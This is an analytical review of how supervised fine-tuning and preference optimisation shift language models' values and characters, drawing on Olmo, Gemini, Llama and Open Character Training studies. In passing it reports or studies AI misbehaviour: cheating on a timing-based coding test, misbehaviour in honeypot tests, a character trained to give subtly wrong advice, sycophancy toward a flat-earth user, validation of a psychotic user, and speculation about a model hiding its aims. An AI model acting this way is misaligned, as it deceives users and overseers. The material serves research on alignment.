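Fine-tuning changed the model's answer when asked whether abortion should be completely legal and free under any circumstances. The pretrained model's answer was that abortion should be legal for the first three months and illegal after that. After fine-tuning on WildChat, the answer began with a statement that an AI language model has no personal opinions, then set out both sides. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the answer was yes. The training data had similar leanings, with 62.8% of the relevant WildChat conversations neutral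 and 61.9% of the relevant Alpaca examples supportive.

Alpaca had a much weaker effect overall than WildChat. For Llama-3-3B, the largest change in any stance on a topic, averaged across the 11 topics, was 0.41 after WildChat and 0.13 after Alpaca. The evidence that SFT moves values strongly therefore comes mostly from WildChat, and much of what models learned from it was to decline to take sides.

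### Ordinary preference data

The researchers then trained the SFT models further with PPO, DPO and SimPO on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs in each. They report little or no drift in values, which they attribute to the small difference in values between the two responses in each pair.

The table shows the largest change in any stance on the three topics with reported UltraFeedback results. The last three rows appear to start from the Llama model trained on WildChat.

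| Training | Abortion | Immigration | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on WildChat | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| SFT on Alpaca | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| PPO on UltraFeedback | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| SimPO on UltraFeedback | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

Preference optimisation moved stances less than SFT on WildChat did, but SimPO moved them slightly more than SFT on Alpaca did, by an average of 0.19 against 0.17. On climate action, SFT on WildChat had raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.25, and SimPO then lowered it by 0.24, nearly cancelling the effect. "Minimal" fairly describes the abortion results, but not SimPO's average shift or its effect on climate action.

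### Pairs with opposite stances

Bhatia and colleagues made pairs with a large value gap to test whether the data or the algorithms were responsible. They took 9,453 prompts on their 11 topics from the two standard sets and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer each one twice, once in support of a position and once against it. They labelled the supporting answer as the chosen one in one set of runs and swapped the labels in the other.

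These are the changes in the probability of the stance that the pairs favoured, for Llama-3-3B after SFT on WildChat:

| Topic and favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty, support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
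| Death penalty, oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |
| Average of 11 topics, support | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| Average of 11 topics, oppose | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |

(The main text gives the 0.46 for immigration as a rise in support. The appendix shows that it was opposition that rose by 0.46, while support fell by 0.06.)

Preference optimisation can change a model's values a great deal after SFT. When the preference pairs favoured support for abortion rights, the DPO model dropped its disclaimer and expressed support in the first sentence, while the PPO model kept the disclaimer almost word for word.

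The researchers say that DPO amplifies stances the model already leans towards and shifts others only part of the way. Immigration fits this description, since opposition rose but did not become the model's main stance. Abortion does not fit, because opposition gained 0.90 and so must have ended at 0.90 or higher. By the same arithmetic, opposition ended above one half on at least five of the 11 topics. The description fits Qwen3-4B better, with average gains of 0.44 towards support and 0.23 towards opposition. How far DPO can reverse a stance seems to depend on the model and the topic.

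Their explanation for the pattern is also doubtful. They write that the gradient is strongest when the SFT model already gives the preferred answer a high probability. But in DPO every pair starts with the same weight of 0.5, however likely its answers are.

The paper's claim about β has a similar problem. According to the paper, a smaller β reduces drift by keeping the model closer to the reference model. In the standard derivation, a smaller β weakens the pull towards the reference model, which is consistent with the paper's account of PPO, where a larger penalty held the model closer. A smaller β might still reduce drift in a short DPO run, because β also scales the gradient, but the cause would then be smaller gradients rather than a stronger pull towards the reference model. The paper's claim is therefore a poor basis for choosing β.

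The results give only limited support for ranking the three algorithms. DPO had a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 20 times the rate for PPO and SimPO, so its larger drifts may be due as much to the learning rate as to the loss. PPO's near-zero drift also depends on the starting model. After SFT on Alpaca, preference pairs that favoured opposition moved the models by an average of 0.36 with PPO and 0.27 with DPO. These figures may themselves be unreliable, because the appendix prints identical drift magnitudes for Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B on every topic, so at least one of the two tables must be wrong.

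The main gap in the evidence for choosing between SFT and DPO is that no model was trained with SFT on the 9,453 supporting answers alone. The DPO data was strongly opinionated text on exactly the tested topics, while the SFT data was general conversations in which those topics came up occasionally.

### Gemini without its later training

The strongest evidence that SFT can be enough comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team ran SFT with the usual Gemini data on the pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the production models, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

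One set of tests put ethical dilemmas from Petri into single prompts and recorded how often the model made the wrong decision and how often it noticed that it was being tested. Another measured how often the model refused harmless requests that look harmful, and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. In a coding test, the model had to speed up a program, as measured by a timing script, and a judge checked whether it cheated. Automated judges also looked for a list of behaviours in the models' answers to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users.

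The SFT-only and production models scored very similarly throughout, which the team had not expected. The team warns against extending the result to other model families and notes that future Gemini versions may differ. It also expects many of the behaviours flagged in the user prompts to be false positives.

The result also does not separate the effects of pretraining and SFT, so some of the behaviour may have been in place before SFT began. Averages can be similar even when answers to the same prompt differ. And if the later stages mostly reward correct code and mathematics, they would be unlikely to change how a model handles a dilemma.

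It also matters who wrote the SFT answers. If some came from earlier Gemini models that had been through preference training, SFT would pass on what those models had learned from it. A developer could then skip preference optimisation for the new model only because the earlier ones had already been through it.

### Olmo's values after each stage

An informal study of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from Ai2, found something quite different. Ai2 had trained the pretrained model with SFT on reasoning, then SFT on ordinary instructions, then DPO, and finally reinforcement learning. The researchers tested the model from each stage on Zhang and colleagues' 43,960 value-conflict messages and ranked 265 values each time.

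The instruction SFT and DPO changed the rankings most. The reasoning SFT changed them less, and reinforcement learning least, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check.

The two large changes went in opposite directions. The instruction SFT included explicit safety data, and it raised cautious values such as "trauma responsiveness". DPO lowered the cautious values again and raised others such as "luxury" and "goal orientation", so the final model did not give safety high priority. After DPO the model also began to validate the beliefs of a user who seemed psychotic. Since these rankings follow refusals closely, much of the apparent change in values that DPO produced may be a single change in how readily the model refuses.

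Ai2 made the model less safe without intending to, and one of the study's extra experiments suggests how this can happen. The researchers trained the SFT version of Olmo on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The model became less safe, even though the chosen answers in that data are safer than the rejected ones. The researchers point out that the chosen answers were still much less safe than what Olmo would have written by itself.

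The same thing could happen with frankness. Suppose the model already tells the cat's owner the truth. In the training pair, the chosen answer is "every cat is different" and the rejected one is "there is nothing you could have done". The pair is correctly labelled, because the chosen answer is the franker of the two, but the model's own answer is franker than both. DPO may well make the evasive answer more likely and the honest one less likely. Besides measuring the value gap between the two answers, the developer should therefore compare the chosen answers with what the model writes before training.

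In another experiment the researchers trained Olmo on about 16,000 of its DPO pairs, first with the original labels and then with the labels flipped. The flipped pairs, which favoured caution, changed the rankings more. Both runs used the same answers, so the difference must come from the model's starting point, an SFT stage that had already taught caution. This supports the idea that DPO reinforces what SFT has taught more easily than it reverses it, although the abortion results show that a full reversal is possible.

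Not every trait moved with DPO. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a standard model of risky choice to the same family of Olmo models. For gambles with explicitly stated outcomes and odds, one fitted parameter was 0.88 after both instruction SFT and DPO, and another went from 0.80 to 0.81. When the odds were implicit, the estimates moved more, but not in a consistent direction. The reasoning version of the model had quite different parameters, and the paper suggests that this was mainly due to SFT. Presumably Ai2's preference pairs had little to do with gambling, so DPO had no contrast to learn from.

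*Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same dependence on data in a different behaviour. It measured sensitivity to superficial features of a supplied text, meaning how much features such as the words it shares with the question affect whether a model relies on the text. SFT changed this sensitivity in the same way in all four models. DPO mostly returned it to its level before SFT, but strengthened one form of it in Llama-3.1-8B. That model was trained on different preference pairs from the others, and the paper attributes the reversal to how the chosen and rejected answers differed in those pairs.

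These studies fit an account in which both SFT and DPO change a model when their training data consistently favour something, which is simpler than saying that SFT sets the values. The consistency has to be in the answers for SFT, and in the difference between the chosen and rejected answers for DPO. Ordinary SFT data nearly always have a consistent manner, but the answers in ordinary preference pairs seldom differ consistently in the values they express.

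### Training both methods for the same trait

A few studies have tested both methods on the same goal. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) used prompts, changes to the model's internal activity, SFT and DPO to try to make models express emotions and personality traits. Instilling emotions is a similar problem to instilling values. The table gives their main results for emotions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

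| | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Everyday sentences rewritten with emotion | User-written texts labelled by emotion |
| Training steps | 2,048 | 128 |
| Open-ended answers with the target emotion | 73.5% | 57.8% |
| Target emotion chosen from a list | 46.7% | 34.0% |
| Distance of word choices from the emotion (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Fluency, out of 5 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Coherence, out of 5 | 4.3 | 3.8 |

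SFT did better on every measure, but the two runs used different data, and the SFT run was 16 times as long. Banayeeanzade and colleagues picked a representative run for each method and excluded any whose fluency score fell below 4. That filter may explain why the DPO run is so short, since they found that longer DPO training affected the emotion unpredictably and consistently damaged the text. SFT's effect grew more smoothly with training. The result is some evidence that DPO is harder to use, but poor evidence of how well each method works with good data.

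Neither method did better than an instruction to act out the emotion on open-ended answers or the multiple-choice question, where the instruction scored 74.6% and 100% respectively. SFT was slightly ahead of the instruction only on word choice, with a distance of 0.56 against 0.59 (lower is better). Developers should include a prompted model in any comparison, because a training method has achieved little if it does worse than a sentence in the system prompt.

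The personality results depended heavily on the test. For extraversion, both SFT and DPO did well on a multiple-choice personality questionnaire. Both did poorly when the models had to describe what they would do in a situation, or when a classifier judged the personality in their essays. The models had learned to describe themselves as extraverts more than to write like extraverts. Their training data consisted of statements that a person with or without the trait might make, much like the items in the questionnaire.

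Chen and Shen come closer to values in the ordinary sense. They trained models towards four values from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, using what they call matched training setups for the two methods. These are the average gains in the target value over the saved checkpoints:

| Target value | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | +0.069 | +0.091 |
| Power | −0.011 | +0.093 |
| Security | −0.118 | −0.148 |
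| Stimulation | +0.253 | +0.081 |

DPO did better on power, and SFT did much better on stimulation. The figure for hedonism is based on a single SFT checkpoint. Both methods moved security in the wrong direction. On the study's normalised measure of side effects on other values, the methods scored almost the same for hedonism and stimulation, but DPO had somewhat larger side effects for power (0.135 against 0.118) and security (0.121 against 0.101).

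Chen and Shen conclude that the two methods follow consistently different paths, and they may be right. But an average over checkpoints mixes early and late stages of training, so it can't show which method does better by the end. Each method did clearly better on one value and both failed on a third, so the choice of value seems to matter at least as much as the choice of method.

Another comparison goes against a prediction based on the training losses. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) trained models to give feedback on essays as human teachers do. The teachers' comments were the demonstrations for SFT and the chosen answers for DPO, with a model's own comments as the rejected answers. The losses suggest that SFT would match how often the teachers used each kind of comment, just as SFT on answers with three headings moved Llama-3.2-3B towards three headings.

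The model trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) asked questions and criticised more often than the teachers whose comments it was trained on. Questions appeared in 41.5% of its comments, against 27% of theirs, and criticism in 29%, against 19%. Its vocabulary was also smaller and more repetitive. It had learned the teachers' phrasing without their judgment about when to use it. A model trained on frank and gentle answers could likewise offer condolences more often than its demonstrations do, including to people who only want an opinion on a business plan.

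The first DPO settings in that study, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0.2, made training unstable and produced malformed comments.

### The same answers with and without rejected ones

The cleanest part of the comparison is between SFT on the chosen answers and DPO on the pairs that contain them. Researchers have tested this for purposes other than instilling values, and their results conflict.

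*Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on its models, compares the two methods on a reasoning model that had already been through SFT. The chosen answers came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. More SFT on the chosen answers lowered the model's score on every test, while DPO on the pairs brought strong gains in mathematics and coding. Ai2 suspects that the chosen answers were weaker than the data the model had already trained on, so it could gain nothing by imitating them but could still learn from the contrast with much worse answers.

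*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) found the reverse for a coding task that involves filling a gap in the middle of a program. SFT on the chosen completions matched or beat the best contrastive method, while DPO on the same pairs collapsed. The paper gives two reasons. The correct completions were chosen to go with mistakes that were hard to spot, so they carried most of the information in the pairs on their own. The task also depends on stopping at the right point, and DPO can push a model towards anything that differs from the rejected answer, including text that runs on too long.

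The two results are compatible if the effect of imitating the chosen answers depends on whether they are better than the model's own. Imitation would then work when the chosen answers are better, as short and correct completions probably were. If they are worse, imitation would do harm, and only the contrast between chosen and rejected answers could help.

Adding DPO after SFT is another way to measure what the preference pairs contribute. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), several teams built SFT and preference data from normative frameworks. Team 1's SFT model beat the starting model on 64% of the team's own prompts and lost on 2%. Adding DPO changed neither figure. In a direct comparison on 150 prompts, the SFT model won 16 times, the SFT-plus-DPO model won 15 times, and the rest were ties or joint failures.

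For Team 2, DPO did seem to help. The model with DPO won 56 comparisons and the SFT model won 36. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty, so the gain may be real but is uncertain. The paper's significance tests don't resolve this because they compare a team's own prompts with the other teams' prompts, not the two models.

### The advantage of going first

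In most of these studies SFT is the first stage after pretraining, and going first can make any method look powerful.

A pretrained model has no settled way of answering questions. Bhatia and colleagues had to add the word "Response:" to their questions to get their pretrained models to respond properly. The first stage of training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant changes thousands of answers at once, including those on immigration. A later stage starts from a model that already has a style of answering and a set of stances. If the SFT model is already frank with the cat's owner in 90% of its answers, DPO can add at most ten percentage points, even if DPO would have been the better way to teach frankness from the start.

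In the Llama experiments, the SFT run on WildChat also had about four times as many examples as the UltraFeedback run, and 27 times as many as the run on synthetic pairs. Its learning rate was twice DPO's and 40 times PPO's. SFT and preference optimisation also used different conversations, with different writers and topics. Any of these differences could produce a large early drift followed by a small late one.

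In the Olmo results, the content of the training data seems to have mattered more than the order of the stages. The first SFT stage, on reasoning, changed the model's value rankings less than the second, on instructions. DPO came third and still made one of the two largest changes. If order were decisive, each stage should have changed the rankings less than the one before.

A cleaner design would start both methods at the same late point in training. Liu and colleagues ran the DPO half of this design. They first prepared their models with SFT data that excluded examples about the values under study, then used DPO to train a separate copy for each of 49 values, on 4,000 pairs per value from public preference sets. Training a second copy for each value with SFT on the chosen responses from the same pairs would remove the differences in order, starting point and subject matter. Comparing results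 across the 49 values would also show whether the better method changes from one value to the next, as it did for Chen and Shen.

### The best case for SFT

On the reading most favourable to SFT, it is enough by itself to instil values. After SFT alone, two production-scale Gemini models behaved much like their finished versions on a wide range of safety tests. Kutasov and colleagues used a small set of good demonstrations to nearly eliminate Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour in honeypot tests. Nobody has published a comparable result for preference pairs alone.

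SFT has also been easier to get right. DPO was unstable or collapsed in the studies of emotions, essay feedback and code completion, and it unintentionally made Olmo less safe. Better preference pairs or settings may fix each of these failures, but a team with one attempt and no experience of DPO has reason to worry about how often first attempts with it fail.

The main weakness of this case is that it shows SFT succeeding and not preference optimisation failing under equal conditions.

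### The best case for preference optimisation

The first argument for preference optimisation is that it needed little data. A model had learned from a quarter of a million conversations to avoid taking sides on abortion, and DPO with 9,453 pairs made it take either side almost every time. This was a larger change than SFT had made on the same topic, and it came after SFT had supposedly fixed the model's stances. The *Olmo 3* test also showed that preference pairs can improve a model even when fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone makes it worse.

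Preference optimisation may have looked weak because researchers mostly tested it on pairs of responses that don't differ in the values they express. A developer who writes pairs to teach a particular value doesn't have that problem.

But the pairs in the abortion experiment were about the tested topics, unlike WildChat. SFT on a few thousand emphatic answers about abortion might have worked just as well. Bhatia and colleagues already have those answers, and training on them would take less compute than their DPO run did. If SFT on the opposing answers also raised opposition to abortion by about 0.90, the rejected answers would have added nothing. If SFT raised opposition by only half as much, with the same starting model, a properly tuned learning rate and the same number of trained tokens as DPO, this would be the first clean evidence that contrasting preferred and rejected answers helps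 to instil a value.

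## Training on pairs first and demonstrations second

Developers who use both methods usually start with SFT and finish with preference optimisation. Maiya and colleagues reversed this order in Open Character Training, the first open version of the character training that Anthropic and other companies use. They trained each model with DPO, had it write about itself and talk to a copy of itself, and then trained it on that text with SFT. Several people have since replicated or modified the method, which makes it the best-documented case of SFT after training on preference pairs.

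### The recipe

Maiya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on eleven characters each. Eight are mostly about manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three, candid, loving and deliberately misaligned, have more to do with values.

For each statement in a constitution, the researchers wrote five user messages and had Llama 3.3 70B write 45 more, which gave about 500 messages per character. They added LIMA, a public set of general prompts. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the chosen answers with the constitution in its system prompt. To help it play the character, the researchers gave it a name, described it as a new AI system, and wrote the first sentence of its private reasoning, which was about expressing its character. The student wrote the rejected answers without the constitution. Nathan Lambert,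 one of the researchers, calls this "a bit of a funny training method" in his newsletter, Interconnects, but says it worked very well.

The DPO stage used about 6 million tokens of data per model and character, with a β of 0.1, a small SFT term and a KL penalty. Both stages used LoRA at rank 64, a batch size of 32 and a learning rate that was presumably 5 × 10⁻⁵, though the paper prints 5⁻⁵ (0.00032).

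Maiya and colleagues call the SFT stage "introspection". The DPO-trained model answers ten prompts a thousand times each, which gives 10,000 self-reflections. The prompts ask, for example, for a diary entry about its beliefs, a letter to an older version of itself, and a Wikipedia-style biography. The model also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself, half on any subject and half with an invitation to reflect.

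The model writes all this with the constitution in its system prompt. The researchers remove the constitution before training, but the conversations keep a short note saying that the other speaker is a copy. The model trains for one epoch on the resulting data, about 8 million tokens. The researchers then merge the LoRA weights from the two stages.

In one biography, the nonchalant Llama expanded its name to "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight guiding principles. A model trained to tell hard truths kindly might write in its diary, "I would rather upset someone than mislead them, but I choose my words with care." Such writing is an unusual kind of demonstration because it describes the value without applying it to anyone's problem. Training on it may or may not make the model franker with the cat's owner.

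### What the introspection stage added

These are the scores from the prefill test, in which the original model writes the first answer, averaged over the eleven characters. The last row gives the results of a comparison of coherence:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 after DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1 after both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Comparisons in which a judge found the two-stage model more coherent than the DPO-only one | 77% | 75% | 88% |

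The two-stage models also stayed in character better on average when instructed to drop the character. These results come from chat, but *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* reports much lower F1 scores for emails that such models write as agents.

GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the coherence judge. A bias towards its own style should have helped the DPO-only models, since the introspection stage trains on the student's writing, so such a bias probably doesn't explain the result.

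Some changes appeared only after introspection. When asked for a haiku, the humorous Llama wrote about snowflakes after DPO, much as the original model did, but after both stages it compared its thoughts to popcorn. The candid Llama began to soften its direct answers with phrases such as "As someone who cares about your health and wellbeing". Such phrases could make an answer to the cat's owner kinder, or just delay the admission.

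General ability mostly held up. The table gives the average score on five standard benchmarks and, separately, the score on one of them, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model favours true answers over common misconceptions.

| | Original | Candid | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, five-test average | 61.2 | 58.7 | 59.9 | 51.1 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
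| Qwen, five-test average | 61.3 | 62.8 | 62.3 | 57.4 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma, five-test average | 55.0 | 56.0 | 56.6 | 51.5 |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |

Maiya and colleagues say that only the misaligned character caused notable losses, which may be by design, because its constitution calls for subtly wrong advice. But Qwen's TruthfulQA score also fell by about 7 points for the candid and loving characters, roughly four times the standard error of the difference. This drop isn't visible in the average because Qwen gained more than 10 points on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. A candid assistant should not get worse at preferring the truth, although this version of TruthfulQA scores the probabilities of set answers rather than what the model would write. The DPO-only models have no published scores on these tests, so it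 isn't clear which training stage lowered the scores.

### What else could explain the gain

It is tempting to conclude that SFT deepens a character that DPO has only begun to instil. The experiment can't establish this, because it has no run with SFT alone and none with more DPO. The introspection stage changed several things at once, and each would need its own control:

| What changed | Control |
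|---|---|
| Total data rose from about 6 to 14 million tokens | DPO on new pairs until the totals match |
| The weights moved further from the original | The DPO-only model with its weight change scaled up |
| The model trained on long conversations, where DPO had used single answers | SFT on ordinary conversations of the same length |
| The model described its own character | SFT on its in-character answers to everyday messages |
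| The training loss switched from DPO to SFT | SFT on the teacher's chosen answers in place of DPO, then the same introspection stage |

The long conversations matter especially for the prefill result, because that test depends on the second answer in a conversation. The model also wrote its reflections with the constitution in its context, so introspection is partly a second round of context distillation. *A list of research directions in character training* adds that the relative importance of the self-reflections and the self-conversations is unknown, and that DPO may not be the best method for the stage before them.

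*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), a large informal replication, applies both stages to 134 personality traits on Qwen3.5-4B. Its teacher model writes both answers in each pair, with the rejected one in the voice of the opposite character. According to the companion site, *Personality in weight space*, the two stages change the weights by about the same amount, in perpendicular directions. The finished model's weights are therefore about 1.4 times as far from the original as the DPO-only model's.

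That extra distance could account for some of the gain by itself. *Persona Cartography* (2026), which trained LoRA weights to raise or lower five broad personality traits, found that multiplying a weight change by a larger number strengthens its trait. Multiplying the DPO stage's change by 1.4 would need no training, so it is the first control to run.

*Personality in weight space* also found that about 15% of the squared size of the average introspection weight change lies along one direction that all 134 traits share. Adding enough of that direction to the original model turns bulleted advice into first-person speech. Five control runs used a constitution that gave the assistant no distinctive personality, and their weight changes lined up with this direction 78% as closely as those of the real traits did. Introspection therefore teaches a model to talk about itself in the first person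 almost regardless of the character. The average DPO weight change has a similar effect, so introspection isn't the only cause. *Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification* used DPO alone, and its model still started volunteering its good motives.

The shared direction explains little of the gain in character, though. On 15 traits, a judge's measure of the intended trait rose by 22.3 after DPO and by 30.3 after both stages. Adding only the shared direction to the DPO-trained model, at slightly more than its usual strength, brought the total rise to 24.5. Most of the difference must therefore come from what the introspection stage teaches about each trait. The introspection weights also carry the trait on their own. In 50 cases, they moved the model's internal activity closer to the correct trait than to any of the other 133, compared with 43 cases for the DPO weights. But DPO-trained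 models wrote the text for the introspection stage, so this doesn't show that SFT could have instilled the traits without the pairs.

*The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B*, an earlier project by the same person, includes the closest thing to a longer DPO run. Training four traits for nine epochs instead of two made their weight changes only about 9% larger and left the relations between those changes almost the same. This suggests that more DPO would not have done what introspection did, but the evidence is weak because the extra epochs repeated the same 214 pairs, nobody compared the models' behaviour, and the learning rate may have been ten times too high.

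### Which stage instilled the character

*Side Effects of Character Training*, a 2026 study, followed one Qwen 2.5 7B model through both stages of training for the loving character. The study used EigenBench, in which a group of models answer moral dilemmas and judge one another's answers against a constitution, with more weight given to the judgments of models that score well.

Most of the rise in lovingness came during DPO, and some checkpoints from the middle of that stage scored at least as high as its last one. The introspection stage, which used SFT, raised the score further, and the model scored highest at the end of it. But DPO had the advantage of going first, and this result covers only one character on one model.

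The study then tested a Qwen model for each of the eleven characters against all eleven constitutions. On average, a model gained 156 Elo points on the constitution it had trained on. The candid character, which the study calls "goodness", gained only 15, probably because Qwen's original training had already taught the model much the same thing. Training on any of the other ten characters lowered the goodness score.

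The most worrying result for a value such as telling hard truths kindly is that training on the loving character made the model follow the candid constitution less well, and training on the candid character made it less loving. Developers should therefore be wary of training candour and kindness separately and merging the results. It is probably safer to write one constitution that covers both and to demonstrate them together in the same answers.

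The sarcastic model had a stranger side effect, scoring higher on the misaligned constitution (+140) than the model trained to be misaligned (+115). A sarcasm prompt without training did not have this effect. Part of the effect may come from judges taking irony literally. When asked whether to hide its growing powers from city officials, the sarcastic model replied with mock enthusiasm, which such a judge would count as agreement. By the study's own account, EigenBench's way of weighting judges is also doubtful when the constitution is malicious. It is also unclear which training stage is responsible, because the main text says the models had been through both stages, while the appendix says they had only been through DPO.

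The recipe can change a model's behaviour even when the constitution is neutral. *Persona Cartography* trained a control model on a constitution with instructions not to vary on any of the five traits. This changed how often Llama apologised for correct answers when a user objected, by almost as much as training it to be more agreeable did. Tests of honesty under pressure after this kind of training therefore need a control model with a neutral constitution, to separate the effect of the recipe from the effect of the values.

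### Changing the order or replacing DPO

*Teaching AI to Embody Characters* describes 47 runs on Llama 3.1 8B that put supervised fine-tuning first. The model trained on introspective text, then on conversations in character, half of them without a system prompt, and then on preference pairs. Across five characters, average agreement with the character rose from 0.57 to 0.79, and the share of hostile prompts that broke the character fell from 65% to 35%.

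The project lists the rise of 0.22 as confirmation that DPO improves adherence to a character, but that figure reflects the combined effect of all three stages. The result shows that a recipe with DPO at the end can work. The project had no runs in the original order, with DPO at the start, so it can't show which order works better.

The blog post *Open Character Training: Does model size matter?* replaced DPO with a reward model and reinforcement learning to train the sycophantic character. The author first fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers, then trained the reward model on the pairs. This rearranged the model's preferences among traits far more than DPO followed by introspection did, but the answers became short and repetitive, often with the same opening words. When the author skipped this fine-tuning and strengthened the KL penalty, the answers were no longer repetitive, but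 they also showed no sign of sycophancy.

The author blames the reward model, which seems to have learned to distinguish the teacher's style from the student's instead of recognising sycophancy. This is the usual problem when the two answers in a pair come from different models. *Persona Cartography* avoided it by having the teacher write both answers, which gave cleaner results than taking the rejected answer from the student.

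The blog post also reports using the original recipe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. After both stages, the 8-billion-parameter model agreed with a user who thought the Earth was flat, while the larger model praised the user's curiosity but kept to the facts. If larger models retain what they learned in earlier training, the effect of each stage on a small model may be a poor predictor of its effect on a large one.

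None of these projects compares the two orders directly, and it would not be hard to do. A developer could divide a set of pairs in half and start four runs from the same model:

1. SFT on the chosen answers from one half, then DPO on the other half.
2. DPO on the second half, then SFT on the first.
3. SFT on all the chosen answers.
4. DPO on all the pairs.

The first two runs use the same data, so any difference between them beyond seed noise comes from the order. The last two show whether combining the methods helps.

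### Why SFT usually comes first

Researchers put SFT before the preference stage for several reasons. Bai and colleagues used it to bring the model's answers closer to the constitution, so that the model would have less to learn by trial and error during reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues recommend SFT on the chosen answers when the model that generated the pairs isn't available, because DPO's reference model should resemble that model. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, DPO did badly without SFT.

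DPO can teach a model some things without SFT first. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied whether Ai2's Olmo 3.1 32B could detect an artificial change to its own internal activity. The ability emerged during the DPO stage, and DPO applied directly to the pretrained model also produced it.

Open Character Training is only a slight exception to the usual order, because all three of its starting models were finished assistants that their developers had already taken through SFT and further training. The full order was SFT, the developer's later training, DPO on the character, and SFT on self-written text. The recipe is evidence about how to add a character to a finished assistant, but it provides little evidence about whether a pretrained model should start with pairs.

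Ending with SFT also has a drawback. In the 134-trait replication, DPO tended to push the weights in opposing directions for adjectives from opposite ends of a personality dimension, such as "warm" and "cold". Their average cosine similarity was −0.08, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. After introspection, it was +0.12. The preference pairs had taught the model what each trait was not, but imitating its own transcripts made the traits more alike. When the researcher swapped the labels on half of the pairs for each of 100 traits, DPO produced no such structure, so the structure came from the contrast between the answers.

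### When each order makes sense

SFT should come first when the model isn't yet an assistant, or when it almost never shows the value. A few hundred good demonstrations could make frank answers common enough for the model to generate useful pairs.

DPO is a good last stage when the remaining mistakes are close to the right answer, for example if the model is gentle and mostly frank but still says "every cat is different" now and then.

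Putting DPO first makes sense when the model is already a competent assistant and the developer wants it to write its own SFT data. The character has to show in the model's behaviour before it starts writing. In the 100-trait sweep, DPO had changed the models so little that many of their self-reflections explained why an assistant has no personality, and SFT on that text could hardly have strengthened a character. Reading fifty of the transcripts before training on them would reveal this problem. It would also show whether DPO had gone too far, since a model that has become blunt will write blunt reflections and then be trained on them.

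If DPO has made the model too blunt, the final SFT stage should use a teacher's frank and gentle answers instead of the model's own, since SFT can in principle correct too much frankness as well as too little. *A list of research directions in character training* gives a more speculative reason to prefer another model's text. If a model were hiding its real aims, training it on its own well-behaved writing could strengthen its habit of behaving well for the wrong reasons.

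## How far the values carry and whether later training removes them

Maiya and colleagues trained their characters on chat and tested them mostly in chat. But developers also use models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as search engines or email, and often train models further after instilling values. A value that looks secure in these tests may therefore not hold when the model works as an agent, or may fade with further training.

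### From chat to email

An informal replication from 2026 tested the Open Character Training models as agents. Each model received a long system prompt, a list of tools and a task, then made tool calls, with simulated results, until it sent an email. The researchers then ran the email's text through the classifier that Maiya and colleagues had trained to recognise their characters. They left out the misaligned character because they couldn't access its weights.

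On chat answers, the classifier's F1 scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 across the three base models, close to the 0.86 to 0.95 that Maiya and colleagues reported. On emails, they ranged from 0.29 to 0.55. Random guessing would score about 0.09, so some of the character carried over. Models that went through only the DPO stage scored 0.18 to 0.26 on emails, so the later SFT on self-written text helped there, as it had in chat. The replication included no models trained with SFT alone, so it can't show whether values carry further with DPO or SFT.

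The low scores may overstate the problem. The classifier was trained on chat answers, so it may misjudge emails, which have their own conventions. A model may also be right to drop its own manner when it writes an email for a user, since few people want to send their landlord a sarcastic email. Asking the same models for emails in ordinary chat would show how much of the drop comes from the email format and how much from working as an agent.

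A test of values can avoid this difficulty by checking the content of the model's reply. Suppose a veterinary clinic uses the model as an agent, and the cat owner's question arrives by email. The model looks up the vet's notes, which say that treatment a day earlier would probably have worked, and then replies. A judge can check whether the reply admits this, however formal its tone.

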